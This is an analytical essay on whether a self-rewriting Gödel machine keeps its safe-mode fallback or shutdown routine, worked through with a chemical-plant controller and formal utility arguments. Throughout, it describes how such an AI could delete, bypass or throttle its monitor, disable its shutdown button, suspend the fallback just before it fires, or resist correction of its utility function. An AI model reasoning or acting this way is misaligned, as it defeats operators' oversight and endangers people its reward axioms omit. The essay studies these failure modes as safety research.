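# Whether a Safe-Mode Fallback Survives Rewrites Justified Only by Utility Proofs

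## How a Gödel machine rewrites itself, and what a fallback mode is

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it finds a formal proof that the rewrite will raise its score. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, proposed the design in 2003, but nobody has built a complete one. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine uses the same kind of self-reference to reason about its own code.

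Engineers often give a machine a fallback mode, a routine that stops normal operation when something goes wrong and puts the machine in a state they regard as safe. A program that can rewrite all of its software can rewrite this routine too, and a Gödel machine only has to prove that the rewrite would give it a higher score. Whether the fallback lasts depends on exactly what the machine has to prove and on what "lasts" means.

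Today's self-rewriting agents follow looser rules. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) finds that practical systems have replaced formal proof with statistical estimates and benchmark scores. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate of improvement, because proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems that can be evaluated only through noisy observations. The original Gödel machine is still the design for which the question of whether a fallback survives can be stated exactly.

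### The machine and its score

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts from a computer with a single life of discrete time steps, $t = 1, 2, \ldots, T$, where $T$ may be unknown. At each step the computer has a state $s$, a string of bits that holds the whole content of its storage, and its surroundings have a state *Env*. A fixed rule $F$, built into the hardware, produces the next $s$ from the current pair. Four stretches of the string matter most:

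- *time*, a clock that the hardware advances;
- *x*, the inputs from the environment;
- *y*, the outputs, for instance control signals to a robot;
- *p*, the software.

The initial software, $p(1)$, has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver, $e$, interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for rewrites worth making.

The score is the utility function $u$. In its typical form it is the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

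$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $E_\mu$ is the expected value under a probability distribution $\mu$ for the environment's reactions. The machine may be given only a set of distributions that contains $\mu$, rather than $\mu$ itself. Designers can choose a different $u$, such as worst-case performance or reward per unit of time, as long as they can define it formally.

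They write it into the axioms, the starting assumptions for every proof, which are part of $p(1)$. Hardware axioms describe $F$. Reward axioms specify how much reward each input adds and how much each computing step and physical action subtracts; in one of Schmidhuber's examples, total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Environment axioms restrict how the world may react, initial-state axioms give the contents of $s(1)$, and utility axioms define $u$. The remaining axioms cover standard mathematics for arithmetic, probability and string handling. A program can contain its own description without circularity because it can include a routine that prints the program's text.

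The reward axioms are the most important to examine for safety, because an accident that changes no reward or cost does not affect $u$, however bad it is for the people nearby.

### From proof to rewrite

The machine uses two more variables in $s$ to change its software. *Switchprog* holds a candidate program for making the change, and *switchbit* is a bit that starts at 0.

The proof searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and gives each one running time in proportion to a weight assigned in advance. A proof technique can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, delete a theorem to save space, or turn an observation of the machine's own storage into a theorem. It can also place a candidate in *switchprog*. No other instructions can alter the proof, so it never contains an invalid step.

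One further instruction, *check()*, tests whether the newest theorem has the form of the target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1), Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0), Env(t_1)]$$

The sign $\oplus$ means "with this bit replaced". The left side is the utility of the machine's state at time $t_1$ with *switchbit* at 1, and the right side is the utility of that state with *switchbit* at 0. If the theorem has this form and there is still time before $t_1$, *check()* sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed, and transfers control to *switchprog*. Nothing else can set the bit or start *switchprog*.

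A gate is a procedure that accepts or refuses proposed rewrites. *check()* is a utility gate because the only proof it requires is about $u$. It examines the last theorem and the clock. What *switchprog* would delete matters only to the extent that the deletion affects $u$.

The target theorem is that switching to the candidate now yields more utility than carrying on with $p$. If *switchbit* is 0, the old program keeps running, including its proof searcher, which may adopt a better rewrite later. The right side of the inequality includes the value of that possibility. Suppose the present software would earn 100 units if it never changed, a candidate found today would earn 110, and further search has an expected yield of 115 because a better candidate is likely to turn up soon. Today's candidate would earn more than the unchanged software but fails the test because 110 is less than 115. Schmidhuber's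 global optimality theorem, that no executed rewrite was worth postponing, depends on this feature. Zhang and colleagues also stress in their restatement of the design that the test compares two whole future paths, rather than the current program with one candidate.

When a candidate would delete the fallback, the alternative on the right side is a machine that has the fallback now but can still remove it later. The comparison does not include any guarantee that the fallback stays until time $T$.

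The proof only has to show which expected utility is larger, not calculate either one. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. The change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so it may be easy to prove that the rewrite is worthwhile even if the exact gain is unknown. A proof in favor of keeping or removing a fallback could be just as short.

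Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem, in which "greater than" becomes "at least":

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1), Env(t_1)] \;\geq\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0), Env(t_1)]$$

The relaxed version of the machine rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not lower utility, while the strict version requires proof that the change will raise it. Both versions accept a rewrite with a clear gain, but only the relaxed version accepts one that leaves utility unchanged. It can therefore delete a fallback whose removal has no effect on utility, while the strict version cannot.

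### What a rewrite may touch

Once *switchprog* has control, it may rewrite all of $s$ except the clock and the inputs, which are reserved for the hardware. It can therefore change any part of $p$, including the problem solver, the proof searcher and even *check()*. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can also rewrite the text of the axioms, although the program cannot edit the stream of rewards, which comes from outside.

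A fallback mode stored in $p$ is therefore ordinary code, like a sorting routine. The initial-state axioms describe it along with the rest of the initial software, but they do not forbid its removal.

Protecting the inputs also does not guarantee that a shutdown button will stop the machine. In Schmidhuber's set-up, *x* changes only after a program has executed an instruction that requests input. If the button's signal reaches the machine through *x*, a rewrite cannot forge or erase the signal there, but it can produce software that never requests it, or that requests it and then does nothing. Pressing the button would then have no effect, even though its hardware still works.

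### The parts of a fallback mode

Fallback modes are common in industry and aviation. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a typical arrangement in industrial plants, where sensors and logic detect a dangerous condition and devices such as valves put the plant into a safe state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recounts a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

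In control engineering, a standard form of this arrangement is the simplex architecture. It pairs a capable but not fully verified controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify, and switches to the backup when the system nears an unsafe region. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends this design to the perception software of autonomous systems.

For a self-rewriting machine it helps to define a fallback mode by four parts:

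- The **trigger** is the condition that calls for the fallback, such as a pressure above some limit or a press of a button.
- The **monitor** is the code that checks whether the trigger condition holds.
- The **safe state** is the state that the designers want the machine to reach.
- The **hand-over** is the code that takes control from the problem solver and brings the machine to the safe state.

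A shutdown routine is a fallback mode whose safe state is "off". Some machines need a different safe state because switching off can be dangerous, as it is for an aircraft in mid-air.

The trigger has to fire before the damage occurs, and often well before. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. Early triggers cause false alarms, and every activation interrupts the machine's work. In a study of the F-16 system, one pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Human operators also weigh a fallback's benefits against its nuisance, but without requiring a proof.

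How ordinary the code can be is plain from a definition by Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*. They write $\alpha$ for the main program, $A$ for the condition under which it may run, and $\beta$ for the backup. In its simplest form, the fallback of $\alpha$ on $\beta$ is then the program

$$(\alpha \downarrow A);\ \text{if } (\neg A)\ \{\beta\}$$

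which runs $\alpha$ as long as $A$ is true and turns to $\beta$ once $A$ is false. The arrow is only shorthand. It expands into the steps of $\alpha$ with tests of $A$ placed among them, and the result uses the same assignments, loops and if-statements as any other program in their language. A fallback of this kind has no single location that one could fence off. Its tests run all through the main program, so that a rewrite meant only to speed up $\alpha$ will pass over them too.

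### Three senses of survival

The claim that a fallback mode survives a rewrite can mean three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

*The code survives* if the text of the routine is still in $p$ after a rewrite. Anyone can check this by comparing the old software with the new, but it doesn't guarantee that the routine can still run. A rewrite may keep the routine but remove the one line that calls it, or raise the trigger's limit to a value that no gauge will ever reach.

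*The behaviour survives* if the machine still goes to the safe state whenever the original trigger condition occurs. The condition must be the original one, because otherwise a rewrite could pass by narrowing the trigger. The behaviour can survive even when the code does not, for example if a rewrite replaces the monitor with a faster one that responds to exactly the same conditions. Establishing that the behaviour survives requires showing what the new program does in every situation where the trigger condition holds, which is much harder than comparing the old and new code.

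*The fallback is inherited* if every later program and every system that the machine builds also has the behaviour. The condition covers systems it builds because a Gödel machine can change the outside world as well as its own storage. Schmidhuber imagines one with a life of 100 years that spends ten of them building faster hardware, after proving that this is worth the time. Such a machine could keep its own fallback intact while the new hardware, which now does all the machine's work, has none. Inheritance is also the hardest sense to prove, partly because of the Löbian obstacle, a limit on how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs can be trusted.

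### A plant controller

The arguments that follow use the example of a Gödel machine that runs a chemical plant. Its problem solver sets feed rates and temperatures, and its software includes a fallback mode for the reactor. The trigger is a pressure above a fixed limit, and the monitor reads the pressure gauge on every control cycle. When the pressure passes the limit, the hand-over closes the feed valve and opens a vent. The safe state is an idle reactor that stays idle until an operator restarts it. The utility function $u$ is the plant's total useful output over the machine's lifetime minus costs, all in the same arbitrary units.

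The monitor lowers utility by $c = 2$ units over that lifetime, because it uses computing time, which the reward axioms count as a loss. For simplicity, assume the fallback fires at most once, with probability $q = 0.001$. When it fires, the plant loses $h = 50$ units of work from the spoiled batch and the days of standstill. A firing also prevents damage worth $d$ units on average, as measured by $u$. This average includes false alarms, which prevent nothing.

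The rewrite is a *switchprog* that deletes the monitor and the hand-over and leaves the rest of the software unchanged. Whether the machine can prove the target theorem for it depends heavily on $d$, which the plant's engineering alone does not determine. If the reward axioms assign a penalty to a wrecked reactor but none to injuries beyond the fence, $d$ includes only the loss of the reactor. Two plants with the same pipes, gauge and fallback code can have very different values of $d$ because their designers wrote different axioms.

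## The case that a utility proof protects the fallback

If an explosion would reduce the plant's utility far more than the fallback does, a machine that maximises that utility will keep the fallback without any special rule about safety code. The designers only have to include the harm from accidents in the reward axioms. The ordinary utility gate then blocks any rewrite that makes accidents more likely without a large enough gain elsewhere.

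### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's main theorem addresses the worry that the machine might delete the fallback for a small early gain and be worse off later. The theorem holds for any utility function that designers can formalise, provided the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. Whenever the machine runs a *switchprog* after proving the target theorem, running it then has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative.

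In the proof, the value of waiting includes every candidate the searcher might still find, possibly infinitely many. If waiting had the higher utility, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber concludes that a consistent system could not have proved it. With the relaxed target theorem, the same argument shows that running the candidate is at least as good as waiting.

The last step needs more than consistency, because consistent axioms can still describe the world wrongly. For example, an axiom that the reactor's pressure never exceeds the limit contradicts nothing in arithmetic or the hardware description, but the machine could use it to prove false statements about the plant. The theorem therefore guarantees the best choice only for the plant that the axioms describe, which may differ from the real one.

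Schmidhuber also answers readers who asked what stops later changes from being destructive if the first self-change may rewrite even the proof searcher. He replies that the first change runs only if it is provably useful, by the present $u$, for all the later changes it sets up. The left side of the target theorem counts utility up to the end of the machine's life, including the effects of whatever the new program does to itself. If a rewrite in year 1 would loosen *check()* and so lead to a ruinous change in year 30, the expected loss in year 30 lowers the utility of the rewrite in year 1. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the "meta-levels" into one, since the machine needs no further proof about how it will later improve its own way of improving.

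For the plant controller, the argument is strongest when the reward axioms count all the harm from an explosion, including injuries outside the plant, and the environment axioms are true. Deleting the fallback then lowers $u$, so the target theorem for the deletion is false and the machine cannot prove it. This does more than a ban on changing the safety code. The machine may still install a faster monitor, because that raises $u$. If it builds new hardware to run the plant, any explosions that hardware would allow also lower $u$, so the new hardware needs a fallback too. The fallback behaviour therefore survives in later systems, even if none of the original code remains.

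### Keeping the utility function

This argument depends on $u$ staying the same. The machine may also rewrite the axioms that define $u$, and a new utility function might not penalize explosions. Schmidhuber allows such a rewrite only if the machine can prove that it is better according to the old function. His example is a "bogus" utility function with large but unfounded rewards. The machine cannot adopt it, because those rewards have no value under the old function.

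In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued generally that self-improving systems will tend to protect their utility functions, because a self-change affects everything the system does afterwards and most changes of goal would be very bad by the system's present goals. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. From then on, it would work against its original goal.

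Omohundro allows three exceptions. Two involve unusual utility functions or threats between rivals, and the third bears directly on fallback modes. If a utility function takes up a lot of storage, the system may gain by deleting the parts it believes it will never use. Omohundro thinks this is unlikely to matter, but the parts of the plant's utility function least likely to be used are the penalties for rare disasters, which give the fallback its value.

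Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned the argument into a proposition with a proof. After each history $h$ of actions and observations, his agent picks an action $a'$ together with the policy $\pi'$ that will make the next choice. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'), \qquad v(\pi, ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(\pi, hao)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less, and $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the probability that the agent assigns to observation $o$. The best policy, $\pi^*$, picks the pair of action and next policy with the highest value. If several pairs tie, it picks one that keeps $\pi^*$ as the next policy.

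Hibbard proves that $\pi^*$ never replaces itself. If it did, the replacement would have to be worth strictly more than $\pi^*$ after at least one possible observation. The utility at that point is the same under both policies, so the replacement would have to pick a better pair than $\pi^*$, which is impossible because $\pi^*$ picks the best pair by definition. The proof assumes a constant discount, an environment that can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain. Hibbard points out that Schmidhuber's strict target theorem has the same strict-gain rule.

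*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) drops the rule about ties and shows that much depends on how designers define the value of an action. Its agents choose a next policy $\pi_{t+1}$ or a next utility function $u_{t+1}$ along with each outward action. In the table, $h'$ is the history after the action and the resulting percept (the agent's next input), and $V$ is the value of what follows. The subscript in $V_t$ means that the agent keeps using its present utility function, $u_t$, to evaluate the future.

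| Agent | Value of an action | What Everitt and colleagues prove |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $E[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')]$ | Switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal |
| Ignorant | $E[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi}(h')]$ | For a given outward action, all self-modifications have equal value |
| Realistic | $E[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')]$ | If the first policy is optimal, so is every policy that the agent switches to |

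The hedonistic agent scores each future with whatever utility function it will have by then. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so a function that always returns 1 gives it the largest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. Once it switches to that function, an explosion does not lower its score. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it changes its code, so it could wreck its safety code by accident. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it recognizes that its new policy will choose later actions. Its later policies therefore remain optimal by the first utility function, however it breaks ties. The proof assumes that the utility function does not depend on self-modifications, that they do not alter the agent's beliefs about its environment, and that the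 agent knows what each modification will do.

A Gödel machine is realistic in this sense. Its target theorem uses the present $u$ on both sides, and the left side accounts for what the rewritten program would do. Everitt and colleagues list it among their examples of self-modifying agents. Their theorem doesn't transfer to it directly, because both they and Hibbard start from an agent that already acts optimally. Schmidhuber expects a Gödel machine's first software to be suboptimal, and the design is meant to improve it. The rule that transfers is to judge a rewrite by the agent's present utility function and by what the new program will do.

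*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that self-modification is no longer harmless when an agent's rationality is bounded. It may cause an exponential decline in performance and gradually misalign an agent that was aligned at first. The paper considers agents that occasionally choose suboptimal actions, are imperfectly aligned with human values, have the wrong discount factor, or have an inaccurate model of the environment. Requiring a proof makes the Gödel machine less prone to careless rewrites, but it doesn't correct an inaccurate model, because the machine's model is its axioms and every proof starts from them.

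Some philosophers reject the general argument for goal preservation. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because after the change it no longer has that goal. But Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that instrumental rationality favours preserving desires even when they are selected at random. This dispute is about what rationality requires of agents in general. It has little bearing on a Gödel machine, because the designers wrote *check()* to require a comparison by the old $u$ before any switch.

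### From the utility function to the fallback

An agent that protects $u$ may not protect a routine that serves $u$. Omohundro's best-known example, from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose utility function rewards winning games of chess. The robot resists any attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It also resists being unplugged, because an unplugged robot wins no games. This robot would endanger a shutdown routine precisely because it keeps its goal.

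Omohundro adds that such systems will shift resources among their parts until a little more of any resource would add the same utility in every part. A monitor that contributes nothing to $u$ would lose its share of computing time. Schmidhuber similarly writes that a Gödel machine may delete most of its initial software, including the proof searcher, if repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward.

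The "safe" modifications in the theorem by Everitt and colleagues are likewise safe only by the standard of the agent's first utility function. Everitt and colleagues warn that if designers specify that function wrongly and later try to correct it, the agent will resist. If the plant's reward axioms omit injuries beyond the fence, an agent that preserves its goals will also preserve that omission.

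The fallback's protection also depends on the probability of the trigger. In the proof by Everitt and colleagues, the agent rejects a policy that would act badly after even one percept, because every percept has positive probability and so a bad reaction to any of them lowers the expected value. A Gödel machine's environment axioms need not give every percept a positive probability. Schmidhuber allows axioms for an entirely predictable environment. In another example he assumes the Speed Prior, a distribution that gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. Designers might choose it to make prediction feasible, but they would also be assuming something about how often a reactor will do something complicated. If the axioms rule out a pressure above the limit, the monitor has no value in $u$, however large the damage $d$ would be.

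Another gap is the machine's own malfunctions. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem covers only the actions the agent chooses. A later policy may act badly after histories that the agent's own choices would never produce. This does no harm in their model, because those histories never occur. They can occur in a real plant, for instance when a damaged memory chip opens the feed valve without the controller choosing to, and engineers often install a fallback for such events. The axioms of the standard Gödel machine describe a computer that always executes its instructions correctly, so protection against these faults adds nothing to $u$. Schmidhuber also sketches a version with error-prone hardware and suggests that it may be the most realistic approach. Axioms for that version could give this kind of fallback some value.

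### The burden of proof

If $u$ does not value the fallback, its only remaining protection is that the machine cannot delete it without a proof. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too much time or storage. Without such a proof, the initial software stays in place.

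This defence can be stronger when the designers know little about how the reactor behaves. Suppose they give the machine a wide set of possible probability distributions. If the fallback is worth having under even one of them, the machine cannot prove that deleting it raises utility under all of them. Vague but true axioms therefore protect the fallback better than precise axioms that underestimate the danger.

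However, the machine only has to prove that the rewrite as a whole is worthwhile, and a rewrite may combine deleting the fallback with a valuable change. Suppose the machine finds a new controller that is worth 500 units more than the old one but has no fallback. Finding a version with a fallback would take time and lose 25 units of output. The axioms are too weak to determine exactly what the fallback is worth, but they imply that it is worth at most 20 units. If further search offers nothing better, the machine can prove that switching now is better than waiting by at least 5 units. It then adopts the new controller without having proved that the fallback was useless, and it would need a new proof to put one back.

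Protection that depends on a missing proof also weakens as the proof searcher improves. Schmidhuber's initial searcher works in phases, and in phase $i$ it runs a proof technique of weight $P$ for up to $2^i P$ steps. Suppose the technique that proves the deletion useful has a weight of 1/1000 and needs $10^{15}$ steps. It succeeds in phase 60, after the searcher has used at most about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ steps in total. At a billion steps per second, that could take 73 years, longer than many plants operate. If the machine makes its search a thousand times faster, the same proof takes less than a month.

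Schmidhuber expects the machine to speed up parts of its proof searcher, and he describes other ways later proofs become easier. The searcher can store a successful proof technique and reuse it, so proving that it is useful to remove one idle routine may make the next removal easier to prove. The machine can also turn its observations into theorems, which may fill gaps the designers left in the axioms. The Löbian obstacle may still block some proofs about successors, however fast the search is. But Schmidhuber also expects limited rewrites to be easier to prove useful than total ones, and deleting a monitor and its hand-over is a very limited rewrite.

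## The case that a utility proof lets the fallback be deleted

For the plant controller, a proof that deleting the fallback pays can be a few lines of arithmetic. Deletion saves the monitor's cost, $c = 2$ units. If the pressure passes the limit ($q = 0.001$), it also saves the $h = 50$ units that a firing costs, but lets the damage $d$ happen. Assume that deletion has no effect on which other rewrites the machine finds later. The gain from deletion is then

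$$c + q(h - d) = 2 + 0.001\,(50 - d)$$

If this number is positive, the target theorem for the deletion is true, since waiting would only prolong the monitor's cost.

| Damage $d$ that $u$ counts | Gain from deletion | Best choice by $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05 | Delete |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | Delete |
| 2,050 | 0 | Tie |
| 5,000 | −2.95 | Keep |

The break-even damage is $h + c/q = 2{,}050$ units, or 41 times the utility lost when the fallback fires. Nearly all of it comes from the term $c/q$, because the monitor runs all the time and the accident almost never happens. If the trigger had a probability of one in a million, the damage would have to exceed 2,000,050 units for the fallback to be worth keeping. But if an earlier rewrite reduces the utility lost to running the monitor to 0.1 units, the break-even damage falls to 150.

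The proof uses $d$ as the axioms define it. Suppose an accident would do 100,000 units of damage on average, mostly to people beyond the fence, but the reward axioms count only damage to the reactor, which averages 1,000 units. The machine can then correctly prove that deleting the fallback gains 1.05 units, even though deletion loses 97.95 units when all the damage is counted.

### How the fallback is lost

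Reward axioms can leave out a harm without anyone deciding that they should. An injury in the next street is neither an input to the machine nor a running cost, so it doesn't affect $u$ unless the designers install something that reports it. Some damage does count automatically, such as an explosion that stops production and so stops the reward, which is why $d$ would rarely be zero for a chemical plant. But a toxic leak that leaves the reactor running may not affect the reward. If the fallback is there mainly to prevent such leaks, the monitor reduces $u$ with almost no offsetting gain.

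Even if the monitor takes nothing to run ($c = 0$), deleting it raises expected utility whenever $u$ puts the loss from a firing ($h$) above the damage that the firing prevents ($d$). A shutdown routine that switches the machine off for good has an especially large $h$, because it forfeits all future output. If that output is 10,000 units, the break-even damage for the plant rises from 2,050 to 12,000. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because unplugging would forfeit future wins, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that almost any utility function creates a similar incentive. They add that the problem arises only once an agent is capable enough to consider options such as disabling the shutdown code, which a Gödel machine can do from the start. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting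 some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

The loss from a firing also varies from day to day. Suppose $d$ is 5,000, so the fallback is worth keeping on average, but tonight's batch is worth 8,000 units and the pressure has begun to rise. If the trigger is now almost certain to fire, suspending the fallback until morning gains about 3,000 units. The machine therefore has its strongest case against the fallback just before the fallback would act. It may not find the proof in time, but Schmidhuber gives an example of how easy a limited rewrite can be to justify. At 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine can prove that it should set off for the supermarket now, without first working out the best route.

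Mistakes about the trigger matter as much as mistakes about the damage. If the axioms put $q$ at 0.0001 when it is really 0.001, deletion appears to gain about 1.5 units even with $d$ at 5,000. The machine may also bring $q$ down to zero itself. For example, it might install a new controller and prove from its axioms that this controller never lets the pressure reach the limit. The fallback then has no value in $u$, and deleting it saves 2 units. An engineer would probably keep the backup anyway, because the proof about the controller is only as good as the model of the reactor. The machine has no such reason to keep it, so verifying the main controller can lead the machine to delete the backup.

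Under the relaxed target theorem, the machine can delete the fallback without any gain in utility. A tie could occur if the monitor runs on a processor that would otherwise sit idle, the reward axioms subtract nothing for its steps or for the rewrite, and the axioms imply that the trigger never fires. Whether the fallback survives then depends on which proof the searcher happens to find. If running the monitor instead reduces reward at all and the rewrite doesn't, deletion passes the strict test too.

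A rewrite that keeps the fallback's code but never calls the monitor saves the same 2 units, if $u$ includes a penalty for computing time but not for storage. The machine may also call the monitor less often. Suppose that reading the gauge on every hundredth control cycle lowers utility by only 0.02 units and catches half of the dangerous rises in pressure. This is then better than either keeping the full monitor or deleting it whenever $d$ lies between 90 and 4,010 units. At $d = 3{,}000$, keeping the full monitor has higher expected utility than deleting it, but checking one cycle in a hundred has higher expected utility than either, even though it lets half of the accidents happen. The break-even of 2,050 applies only to a choice between keeping and deleting the monitor.

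### The self-changes that Schmidhuber expects

The design allows for all of these rewrites. The first example in Schmidhuber's list of possible self-improvements is a machine that changes how it divides its time between the proof searcher and the problem solver. Running the monitor less often is the same kind of change. Another example is a machine that rewrites its problem solver to carry out experiments, because the knowledge may raise later reward. At the plant, a useful experiment might be to run the reactor close to its pressure limit, where the fallback would interrupt it.

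Other items on the list concern the rules by which the machine judges its rewrites. To speed things up, it might replace or supplement its axioms with theorems that follow from them. Once it has proved that the trigger never fires, it has little use for axioms about the damage from an explosion. If it drops them, it may no longer be able to prove that a fallback is worth restoring. The machine can change $u$ only if the new version is provably better according to the old one, and the same condition applies to the target theorem. A machine that starts with the strict theorem could therefore switch to the relaxed one if it can prove that the relaxed one would yield more utility.

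Schmidhuber does not expect the machine to delete its proof searcher in many cases, and he calls the repetitive environments where this would increase utility "uninteresting". A plant that makes the same product every day might be close to such an environment. Without a proof searcher, the machine could not reinstate a fallback it had deleted earlier.

Schmidhuber considers the lack of protected code an advantage over earlier designs with a fixed proof searcher, and he writes that his optimality theorem depends on all of the software being modifiable.

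### Insurance against the designers' mistakes

A defender of the utility gate can reply that most of these losses begin with a mistake, such as a harm missing from $u$ or a wrong probability in the axioms. With the right $u$ and true axioms, the machine would remove the fallback only when removing it was the right thing to do. This is correct, but designers install fallbacks largely because they expect to have made mistakes. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes the purpose of a shutdown button as stopping the system when all other assurances have failed. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which a machine tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is.)

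In this sense, a fallback is insurance against errors in $u$ or in the axioms. Suppose the plant's designers wrote $d = 1{,}000$ into the reward axioms but think there is a 1 percent chance that they overlooked a harm of a million units. By their estimate, the expected damage from an accident is 11,000 units, so deleting the fallback loses 8.95 units. The machine proves that deletion gains 1.05 units. The difference of 10 units is the value of the insurance, which the proof omits because it assumes the axioms are true.

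The designers could write the 1 percent into the axioms, and $u$ would then protect the fallback. That works for any doubt they can put into a formula, but not for a harm nobody has thought of or an error in the formula. Such errors are hard to rule out. Soares and colleagues recall an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to evolve an oscillator, and one of its solutions turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

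The insurance also has limits. A pressure monitor covers only mistakes that eventually raise the pressure, so it would miss a reactor that slowly poisons the groundwater at normal pressure. A shutdown button covers more, since operators can press it for any reason, including ones they could not have explained to the machine in advance. But it is also the kind of fallback most likely to score as a loss under a mistaken $u$. If the operators press it because $u$ is wrong, the shutdown will usually lower the machine's expected score under that same $u$.

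### A machine that is unsure of its own utility

The best reply to the insurance argument is to build a machine that treats its utility function as something it has yet to find out. A press of the button then tells it something that it wants to know. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyze this idea with one robot and one human. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it is uncertain what an action $a$ is worth to the human. It can act at once and bypass the human, it can propose the action and wait, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

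$$\Delta = E[\pi(U_a)\,U_a] - \max\{E[U_a],\, 0\}$$

Here $U_a$ is the action's value to the human and $\pi(U_a)$ is the probability that the human allows it. The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the expected value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is higher.

Suppose the plant controller is considering raising the operating temperature. It assigns probability $p$ to a gain of 100 units for the operators and probability $1-p$ to a loss of 50. The table compares acting at once with asking an operator who never errs, and with asking one who errs one time in ten.

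| $p$ | Act at once | Ask, no errors | $\Delta$, no errors | Ask, 10% errors | $\Delta$, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 52 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 85 | 90 | 5 | 80.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.99 | 98.5 | 99 | 0.5 | 89.05 | −9.45 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90 | −10 |

In the first row, the controller gains 20 units by asking, because a perfect operator stops the change exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The machine keeps its off switch because asking such a human gives it information without lowering its expected utility.

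The incentive shrinks with the uncertainty. At $p = 0.99$ the operator would overrule the controller only once in a hundred times, so asking gains just half a unit. If keeping the button costs 2 units, as the plant's monitor does, even a perfect operator is not worth asking once $p$ exceeds 0.96. Human error makes the incentive disappear sooner. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the game to any belief about $U_a$ and any rate of error. In their analysis, waiting is worth

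$$p^+ r^+ e^+ + p^-(1 - r^-)\,e^-$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the action is good or bad, $e^+$ and $e^-$ are its average values in the two cases, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the probabilities that the human then chooses correctly. With an operator who is right nine times in ten, the controller stops asking at $p$ of about 0.82. A robot that is completely certain should wait only for a human who never errs.

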